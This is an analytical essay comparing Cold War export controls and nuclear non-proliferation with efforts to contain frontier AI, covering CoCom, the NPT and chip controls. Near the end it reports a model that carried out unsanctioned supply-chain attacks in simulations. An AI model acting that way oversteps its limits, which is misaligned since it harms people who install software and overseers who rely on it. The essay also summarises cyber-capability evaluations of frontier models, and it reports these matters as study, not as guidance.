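Soviet documents that a KGB officer passed to French intelligence show that a lot of controlled technology leaked through the embargo. According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, another chapter of the 1987 study, the documents record that Soviet collectors fully met about 3,500 requests from industry between 1976 and 1980. About 70% of the items they obtained were under Western export controls. But those 3,500 were only half of the requests, and the collectors had a strong incentive to exaggerate their success. The embargo evidently covered things that Soviet industry badly wanted and often could not get.

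The third lesson is that export controls damage alliances. Washington repeatedly wanted longer lists and stricter enforcement than its partners did, and in 1982 it tried to impose its controls on foreign companies. Lind and Mastanduno stress that these disputes arose under favourable conditions. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and repeated crises, such as those over Berlin, reminded them of the Soviet threat.

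They think most of these conditions are worse in the case of China:

- **Fear.** Japan's view of China is fairly close to the American one. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking China or being drawn into a war, and the Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese military threat.
- **Trade.** The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
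- **Retaliation.** The Soviet Union could do little to punish countries that restricted their exports. China can withhold minerals that their industries need, and has done so.
- **Organisation.** CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. The United States now bargains with one government at a time, and Chinese companies stockpile goods before the later governments act.
- **Use of technology.** Chinese companies compete abroad and have repeatedly improved on technology that they first imported, for example in solar panels and batteries.

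One condition is still favourable, because the United States and its close partners again control most of the relevant technology, above all advanced chips.

Marks wants the United States to organise a new CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides openly, and some might refuse. A formal body would at least end the delays that allow stockpiling, so the disagreement is partly about how many governments would join. Neither side thinks the United States can make the controls work alone. In the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno says export controls are still worth the effort if the list of controlled items stays short, but that at best they make "a modest contribution" to staying ahead.

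### Whether the embargo widened the gap in computing

Soviet computing is the best evidence that the embargo achieved more than this. In the late 1950s Soviet computer scientists seriously challenged their Western rivals. By 1987 the National Academies panel judged that the Soviet Union was on average five to ten years behind in most dual-use technologies and was not closing the gap.

Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis in history, argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap in computing much more than anyone had expected. The crucial decision came in 1967, when the Soviet leadership put importing and copying foreign computers ahead of developing its own. Only months earlier, the United States had relaxed its policy to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in eastern Europe. Soviet engineers and their eastern European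 partners then copied IBM's System/360, which had appeared in 1964, and their first versions went into production around 1972.

A country that copies technology has to wait for the original to go on sale, obtain one, work out how it was made and build a factory. However good its engineers are, it will trail by at least the time these steps take. The National Academies panel also thought that dependence on outdated Western equipment had maintained or perhaps widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computing, but it did not attribute this to the embargo.

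If this explanation is right, partial access hurt Soviet computing. CoCom let older machines through and withheld the newest, which made copying look attractive to Soviet planners. A total embargo might have forced them to keep supporting their own designers, although central planning could have held those designers back just as much. Soviet efforts to get Western computers were wasteful in any case. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

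American officials reached a different result for microelectronics, calculating that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both findings could be correct, because the panel's average covered many technologies. But the Pentagon was arguing for stricter controls at the time, and a finding that the lead was shrinking rapidly helped its case.

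### What the embargo achieved and what it cost

The answers to the four questions about any attempt at containment depend on which goods one considers.

| | Arms and nuclear goods | Advanced dual-use goods | Wider trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | NATO's lead in weapons | The technology behind future weapons | The rival's general economic strength |
| Means and cost | Export licences, with few lost sales | Licences and customs checks, with substantial lost business | Pressure on allies, with serious quarrels |
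| Who shared the fear | All members | All in principle, but less during détente | Mainly the United States, except during the Korean War |
| Result | Little open trade, so the Soviets relied on spying | Probably some delay, with many leaks | Allies dropped the China differential, and the pipeline went ahead |

The embargo clearly tended to succeed where CoCom's members agreed, but shared fear may not be the whole reason. Members also gave up little by refusing to sell missiles to Moscow, whereas a ban on pipeline equipment put people out of work. Goods that everyone feared to sell were often goods that few companies expected to sell, so we cannot tell from CoCom's history alone whether shared fear or the small loss of business mattered more.

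Lind and Mastanduno point out that the embargo failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. The fairer measure is how many years it delayed Soviet progress in particular technologies, and at what cost to the exporters. The delay cannot have been longer than the Soviet lag, unless the Soviet Union would otherwise have taken the lead. The official American figures for microelectronics in the mid-1980s therefore imply a delay of at most four to six years. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because Soviet industry would have lagged anyway. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated the American lead in electronics at two to five years and called the controls one of its causes. Nobody seems to have shown convincingly how much of the lead was due to the controls.

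The National Academies panel thought that losing a few units of most products had little military significance, because copying a chip, for example, requires a whole manufacturing system. But a few machines that make other things, such as the ball-bearing grinders, could matter a great deal. This supports a short embargo list that concentrates on production equipment.

A study for the same panel estimated that the controls directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, or $17.1 billion with indirect effects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The direct cost was about 0.2% of American output that year. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, rejected the panel's conclusion and said that weaker controls would hand the Soviets American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* gives a better objection,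 that lost sales usually overstate the loss to an economy.

Even so, part of the damage may have outlasted the controls. European companies repeatedly told the panel that they were replacing controlled American products with products from elsewhere. With each replacement, an American company lost a customer and fewer goods were subject to American re-export rules.

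## Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons

The members of CoCom disagreed least about arms and nuclear goods, which none of them wanted the Soviet Union to have. From the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union also helped stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The effort to limit the number of nuclear-armed states is the strongest evidence that governments can contain a capability, and people who want controls on AI often cite it.

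In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and, most recently, North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, points out in Asterisk that almost every other invention of the 1940s, such as the jet engine and the computer, has spread throughout the world.

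Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. China and Israel had it by then, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The other four (Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany) never built one. The forecasters assumed that a state able to make the bomb would make it, but some of these states might well have stopped without outside pressure. Sweden gave up its programme although it belonged to no alliance. The difference between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine is therefore a poor measure of how many states the policy stopped.

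### Plants, inspectors and suppliers

The basic design of a bomb leaked out quickly, but the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is hard to get. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and a weapon normally uses about 90%, which a country reaches by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, but it must be extracted from the intensely radioactive spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Few countries have the plants to produce either material, so governments trying to stop the spread of weapons know which facilities to look for.

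The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspection, which became the inspectors' main task. Inspectors compare the material that enters and leaves a plant with the operator's records, and use seals and cameras to detect removals between visits. For decades they mostly checked sites that governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. About 140 states have accepted it.

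A patient government can still get close to a bomb without breaking the rules. Enriching uranium to 4% for a power reactor takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. Inspection provides a warning, and other governments then have to act on it.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded with a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on wider rules. They badly needed such rules because, according to *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, an analysis from the 1970s, exporters were offering weaker safeguards than their rivals to win orders after the 1973 oil crisis. West Germany was selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, and France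 was offering reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among suppliers largely determines how fast nuclear weapons spread. Without a cartel, buyers can play suppliers off against each other until one of them drops its conditions. She argues that the great powers could restrain the market when they were on reasonable terms, as during détente, and expects this to be harder in a world of several rival powers.

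The restrictions also benefited some sellers by keeping out competitors. Four firms dominated the world market for uranium enrichment when *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* (2009) appeared, and their host governments discouraged other countries from building their own plants. CoCom, in contrast, mostly asked companies to give up sales.

### Guarantees and threats

A state that could build the plants still has to decide whether it wants the bomb. Suppose the bomb is worth V to it and would cost K, including any sanctions. With B and q again standing for the value of a protector's support and the chance of losing it, the state has reason to refrain if

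K + qB > V

Supplier rules and sanctions raise K. A security guarantee lowers V by making the bomb less necessary, and the protector can also threaten to withdraw the guarantee if the protected state seeks a bomb.

West Germany is the most important example. Its 1954 pledge covered only production on its own territory, and in the early 1960s it still refused to give up the nuclear option entirely. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020), the Kennedy administration agreed to keep a sizeable force in Germany more or less permanently, and any step toward an independent German bomb would have put that force at risk. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also thought that Moscow might treat a German bomb as a cause for war. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975. American leverage was weaker than it looks, since the United States could hardly abandon one of its vital interests, and historians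 still argue about whether West German leaders wanted the bomb.

American leverage is easier to see in South Korea. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two divisions there, which made the bomb more attractive, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme soon afterwards. When he tried to buy a French reprocessing plant, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship with Washington, and they pressed France and Canada not to help. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. The American troops still in the country gave Washington leverage because it could threaten to withdraw them.

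Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme after China's first test in 1964 and used a Canadian research reactor similar to India's. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, but some of the work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Washington still had leverage after the American defence treaty ended in 1980 because Taiwan had no other significant source of arms, but it needed intelligence from inside the programme to know when to use that leverage.

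India had no such protector. It lost a border war to China in 1962, China tested a bomb two years later, and India could not get a reliable security guarantee from any great power. With B close to zero, outsiders could only raise the cost. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and the new supplier rules slowed India's programme, but India tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power.

Pakistan did depend on American help, and Washington cut off most of its aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to the programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". Aid resumed on a large scale under Reagan, and for most of the 1980s Pakistan's leaders could reasonably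 assume that q was very small. Washington cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, but by then Pakistan could already build a bomb.

North Korea is a harder case because it had two protectors. The Soviet Union persuaded it to join the NPT in 1985, but Soviet support ended a few years later, which made a bomb more valuable to North Korea. China continued to supply food and fuel. Beijing could have cut them off, but it feared the collapse of a neighbouring Communist state more than that state's weapons. North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

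Neither the formula nor dependence explains everything. Britain and France built bombs even though they relied on American protection, France partly because de Gaulle did not trust the American promise. But the six cases here follow a fairly consistent pattern: the three states that gave up had a protector able and willing to threaten them, and the three that went ahead lacked one, at least at the decisive moment.

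Private suppliers were another weakness. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Dutch firm where he worked and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From the late 1980s he and a group of businessmen in Europe, Asia and the Middle East sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. How much the Pakistani government knew is still disputed. In October 2003 the United States and its partners stopped a ship taking Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later.

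Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well against Khan. That is true of Libya, which bought thousands of parts and even a bomb design but never got an enrichment plant working. It is much less true of Iran and North Korea, whose engineers built such plants. A stolen design saved years of work only for a country with enough engineers to use it.

### Why Washington and Moscow cooperated

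The two superpowers agreed on non-proliferation although each regarded the other as its main enemy. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how they did it. In February 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Rusk that his government worried about nuclear weapons reaching any country, but especially Germany. Rusk answered that the United States was most concerned about China. China tested a nuclear weapon that October, although the CIA considered the country barely able to feed itself, and the test persuaded both governments that many others could follow.

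The obstacle was an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germans. Moscow refused to sign any treaty that allowed it. President Johnson had supported the fleet because he thought Kennedy and Congress wanted it, but he quietly dropped it once he found that he was mistaken and that it was blocking a treaty. McNamara offered the allies a committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, to discuss nuclear plans. In late 1966 the Soviet Union in turn stopped objecting to the American weapons already stationed in Europe. American troops guarded these weapons, but allied forces would use them in wartime. An American official had suggested wording that "neither expressly permits nor prohibits" such arrangements, and the two sides settled on similar wording.

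McDonnell compares this success with two failures, including the moratorium on nuclear tests that the superpowers observed from 1958 to 1961. New data had shown that underground tests would be easier to hide than American scientists had thought. Washington then wanted many inspections, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than three a year. McDonnell concludes that rivals cooperate when neither gains an advantage, when leaders are thinking years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Three cases from the early Cold War cannot establish a general rule, but the comparison explains why the NPT was easier. A German bomb would have made both superpowers less secure, and neither could have hidden a NATO fleet.

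Historians disagree about how central this policy was. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that the United States has tried since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among both friends and enemies. He treats this as a separate goal from containing the Soviet Union and traces it to self-interest, since a small country with a bomb could strike the United States or limit its freedom to act.

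Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, describe the regime as collusion between the superpowers. Most states, they argue, would rather live without the bomb than in a world where everyone has it, so they comply if they expect others to comply. A few want it regardless and have to be coerced. If only one superpower did this, it would bear the whole burden, and its rival could win over the state under pressure by offering help, so the two had to act together. Until the 1960s each had seen some advantage in helping selected allies get nuclear weapons, but France and China then became much less obedient once they had, or were about to get, their own. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the Nonproliferation Treaty or broke it. They concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation,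 which earlier statistical studies had not found.

Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian, objects to both accounts in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks the superpowers changed course mainly because the Soviet Union could by then destroy American cities, which made a stable settlement in Europe urgent. He also stresses the exceptions. A Soviet diplomat in the late 1960s explained that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian bomb would cause no serious tension. When India tested in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China. The United States was similarly lenient toward Pakistan after 1979. Nuti argues persuasively that each superpower relaxed the rules when it needed a partner against a more important enemy, which makes non-proliferation look less independent of the Cold War than Gavin suggests.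 The exceptions are less of a problem for Coe and Vaynman, whose theory requires only that the superpowers usually supported each other.

The cooperation limited the number of nuclear states but did very little to limit the superpowers' own arsenals, which still held about 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. The cooperation also may not last. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective, and *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) warns that an arms race between the United States, China and Russia would erode the non-proliferation regime.

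### How far the analogy with AI holds

In 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who has worked out the idea in the most detail, compares advanced AI chips to enriched uranium in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Both are hard to produce, and he thinks both give governments something physical to control. The leading critics, Klyman and Piliero, accept this one similarity in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) but think the differences outweigh it.

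Belfield makes a good case that frontier AI training would be harder to hide than uranium enrichment. By 2030 a single training run could require a data centre that uses 5 gigawatts, about as much power as a city of a million people. But an inspector can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched, whereas a data centre looks the same whether it is training a medical model or one that attacks computer networks. Robichaud, who is sympathetic to the nuclear analogy, concedes this. Running a finished model also takes far less equipment than training it, so inspectors who can find the training site may still miss later misuse.

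The inputs to frontier AI are at least as scarce as those to nuclear weapons. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. He adds that chips are hard to stockpile because they soon become outdated. But the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and has changed little since 1945, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as developers find better methods. A chip shortage can therefore delay a particular ability but not prevent it permanently. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in these methods would weaken his scheme.

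The number of suppliers depends on which product we count. Few companies make the chips, but Klyman and Piliero note that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments only two. In the nuclear market, governments owned or closely supervised most of the sellers. Belfield replies that rising costs will leave only five to ten of the largest companies able to train frontier models. If he is right, there will be few enough companies to supervise. But if Gheorghe's argument applies here, even a few sellers will undercut each other unless their governments agree on rules.

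Civilian value is a more serious problem. A country can have nuclear electricity without building an enrichment or reprocessing plant, because it can buy fuel from abroad. This provides a usable line between peaceful and military use, though not the hard one Klyman and Piliero describe, since civilian plants also enrich uranium and some reprocess fuel. Some experts have long feared that nuclear power provides a route to the bomb, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2022) argues that it seldom does. Exporters could therefore reward restraint with reactors at a tolerable risk. The nearest equivalent in AI is to sell hosted access and keep the weights. But the same model that helps a chemist design a drug may help a terrorist make a poison, so selling access can spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

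The analogy between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is weakest when it comes to copying. Libya had bomb designs from A. Q. Khan but never built a bomb, because it still needed an enrichment plant and fissile material. Model weights are already the finished product, and they can be stolen by copying a file. Klyman and Piliero add that removing a published model's safeguards costs little.

It is also unclear what would count as having the capability. A nuclear test used to show that a state had the bomb, although Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, describes a spectrum of states that keep the option open or conceal what they have. AI has no equivalent of a first test, and regulators have used the amount of computing in a training run as a rough substitute, with 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold. Belfield expects them to raise it over time so that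 it covers only the largest models. A rising threshold can protect a lead over a rival, but it does not contain a fixed danger, because it stops covering models that it once covered.

Belfield proposes an NPT for AI, a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import large quantities of advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for AI developers. The NPT similarly bars members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear states that do not accept inspection. He suggests starting with a register of chips, which might need reports from only six companies. He admits that the scheme would encourage smuggling, anger excluded countries and possibly increase tension with China. These drawbacks are serious, but the NPT survived similar ones.

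Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what governments do with AI than who has it. Their precedents include the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres, and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Such agreements can last even as the technology changes. But they do nothing about criminals, and in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the hacking pledge.

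Robichaud is encouraged by how slowly the nuclear regime grew. Its first rules were weak, and it took about thirty years and several shocks to make them reasonably strong. Governments may not have that much time with AI. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter, who come from non-proliferation, write that frontier AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

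Even with more time, frontier AI would be difficult to contain if most countries wanted it. The superpowers Coe and Vaynman describe had the resources to enforce the nuclear rules because most states complied willingly. For most governments the bomb was expensive, dangerous and of no everyday use, so they lost little by giving it up. Few governments would see the most capable AI systems this way, because those systems could bring growth and better medicine as well as military power. Those trying to contain AI would therefore have to coerce many states instead of a handful, and enforcement would take more resources.

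## Whether denying frontier AI serves a vital interest

Kennan could list the industrial regions he wanted to keep from Soviet control and explain how losing them would endanger the United States. But American officials have at least three interests in controlling who gets frontier AI, and a policy that serves one may damage another.

### Three interests and how they conflict

- Keeping a rival state behind in military and economic power. For the United States the rival is China. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, calls technology the central front of that rivalry. He was President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began.
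- Keeping the means of mass harm from criminals, terrorists and weak states.
- Keeping the world's customers on one country's technology. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." By the stack he meant the chips, data centres and software that AI runs on.

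| | Lead over China | Protection from criminals and terrorists | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Size of the gap | What the models within anyone's reach can do | Share of the world's AI use |
| China's role | Target | Necessary partner | Possible customer |
| Foreign buyers | Supply allies, refuse China | Supply those who accept checks | Supply nearly everyone |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | Bad if China can copy it | Bad whoever does it | Tempting, because free models attract users |

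Protecting American market share means selling China chips that the United States would withhold to keep its lead. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy one of Nvidia's better chips, partly in the hope of reinforcing American technical standards. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, warns in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Chinese companies could use such chips to spread their own cheaper technology around the world. If he is right, the sales could reduce American market share.

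The conflict over China's role is harder to resolve. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues that in 2022 Washington had to choose between denying China chips and enlisting its help to keep AI from terrorists.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, replied that the best open-weight models come from China, so slowing Chinese developers also slows the spread of dangerous models. He added that enemies can cooperate on narrow problems. The United States quietly worked with Moscow on permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. That precedent is less encouraging for AI, because the Soviet Union gave up nothing by locking its own weapons, while a Chinese company that stopped publishing its models would lose one of its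 best ways of winning foreign users.

Hosted access makes it easier to sell widely while keeping criminals out. Mallaby recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI cut off attackers who were using their models against targets in Mexico. But in June 2026 the American government used the same power to cut off ordinary customers. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, thinks European and Asian buyers are now looking for less erratic suppliers.

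### What the models can do to computer networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

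A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and tracks the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. How far they beat it is unclear, because only six of the institute's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

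These simulations were easier than most real targets because nobody defended the networks and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network. But many small companies and local authorities probably have systems like that.

Later models have gone further. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's newest model solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, whereas its predecessor solved 34. Irregular ran the tests with OpenAI. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that none of Astra's successful attacks in those tests was against a fully hardened target, and that it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In separate tests led by OpenAI's experts, Astra took less than 12 hours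 to build a working attack on the hardened core of an operating system. The attack gave an ordinary user greater control over the machine.

OpenAI sets its own danger levels, and under the rules it published in April 2025, a model reaches the highest cyber level, Critical, if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names Astra as the company's first model at that level. This judgement is hard to compare with Irregular's results because the two rest on different tests. OpenAI also has mixed incentives, since a warning attracts attention to a model but makes it harder to sell.

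Lewis thinks the alarm over Mythos was overstated. Hackers have used automated tools to find software flaws for years, and he counts at least four other countries with hacking abilities close to America's. In his view, the American advantage lies in the skill of the people using the tools. He would rather require companies to make safer software, and expects AI to help them do it. That expectation is well supported. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system many firewalls use.

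Lewis's argument is much stronger for states than for criminals, because a government with expert hackers gains little from a tool that imitates them. A model that can carry out 32 steps unaided gives a gang without experts the skill that Lewis considers decisive. The attack in Mexico is also a counterexample to his claim that AI, unlike missiles or chemical weapons, has caused no real-world harm. Ferguson mentions another, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude.

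Some of the danger does not depend on who owns the model. In a post of 28 September, the AI Security Institute (2026) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install. Keeping Astra away from China or criminals would not prevent these attacks, because the model can carry them out while working for a legitimate customer.

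### What they can do for would-be poisoners

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that some models already beat experts on written tests of virology. It argues that AI could help a similar group do far worse than Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to make biological weapons and failed, which suggests that practical skill is a serious obstacle.

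Only one randomised trial seems to have tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 people attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

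This result is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists. According to Anthropic's system card for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (June 2026), Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. No similar trial with 2026 models appears to exist.

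### Whether a lead over China is vital

McGuire wants the United States to keep as large a lead over China as possible. He expects AI to improve military logistics and battlefield decisions, and to give the side with better models an advantage in cyber operations. Biden's officials considered and rejected managing the technology jointly with China. By McGuire's account, they thought a lasting lead was achievable and doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith, because it regards arms control as a trick that helped the United States win the Cold War.

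He says that however large the United States' lead is, a smaller one would be worse. This may be true, but it doesn't help officials decide how much to sacrifice for the lead. Kennan's list was useful because officials could use it to see where they could stop. An interest in the largest possible lead has no such limit, and neither did NSC 68.

The value of a lead depends on its size. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every d months, a country with a lead of L months has models that can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as its rival's can. The AI Security Institute estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, so a lead of 8 months gives a factor of about 3, 12 months about 6, and 24 months about 34. Ferguson reports that Anthropic wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic believes in such a policy, but it also competes with Chinese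 developers and would profit from it.

AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into power. Mallaby doubts that a lead of three to six months matters much, since an army or a company may take longer than that to put a new model to use. McGuire partly agrees, but thinks no advantage in deployment could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. The 2026 war in Iran supports Mallaby's doubts. American forces used AI to help select targets and, according to the Pentagon, struck more than 2,000 in four days. Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated AI's part in the strikes, and notes that AI provided no solution when Iran used threats, mines and a few drones to close the Strait of Hormuz.

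Kahl disagrees that the United States and China are in a single race with one winner. He and Jim Mitre count five contests: innovation, military use, economic use, the global market, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should avoid. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, but China installs far more industrial robots. He finds little difference between the two countries' best models for translation, routine coding and customer service. He expects each country to lead in some fields.

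This describes most of the competition better, but it doesn't settle whether one of the five contests matters more than the rest. Some people in American laboratories believe that AI will soon design its own successors, and that the first developer to reach this point will gain a permanent lead. Mallaby calls this a delusion because putting models to work will still be slow. McGuire adds that rivals can copy part of each advance through distillation. These are good reasons to expect that a lead would not be permanent, but it could still matter, since even a few years ahead could allow a country to build weapons that its rival cannot counter.

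### Deterrence and arms control

Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to resist long before the United States reaches such a lead. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. A state that sees a rival close to AI dominance, or close to losing control of its own AI, would sabotage the project by hacking it or, at worst, bombing its data centres. Both sides know this, so neither should risk trying for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already exists.

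If it does, McGuire's largest possible lead is dangerous. But a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody knows when an AI project becomes threatening enough to bomb. And when the United States alone had the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, Stalin responded with spies and a crash programme of his own, and did not attack American laboratories. China may well respond to an American lead in AI the same way.

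Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between great powers and direct non-proliferation at terrorists and small pariah states, whom threats may not deter. They would restrict a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses if it favours attackers over defenders and the harm could become catastrophic. They would let a technology that favours defenders spread freely, and they consider restriction debatable when a technology favours attackers but the harm stays local. Engineered viruses meet both conditions for restriction, as do attacks on power and water systems, many of which run software that is years out of date. Attacks on web browsers probably do not, because browser makers fix flaws quickly.

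They do not entirely exempt China from the restrictions. One of their examples of smuggling that inspectors should stop is a shipment of chips diverted from Singapore to China.

Ferguson, a historian, fears that China will act before the United States can exploit its advantage, most likely by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where nearly all advanced chips are made. He therefore wants détente, including an arms-control agreement that covers AI. The two countries would use their joint dominance to keep models as capable as Mythos from everyone else, and American companies would have to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public. The Soviet Union did not negotiate seriously until it had caught up, but he thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable.

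China Books Review's *Before parity* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history and expects no credible talks on control until China has comparable models. In the meantime, it proposes a smaller step, in which developers in either country would hold back any model well beyond the state of the art while others repaired their defences. The United States could also let Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to check the software of selected Chinese companies. This might work without much trust, because China would get something useful immediately. But it would also help a rival protect its networks from American intelligence agencies, which would surely object.

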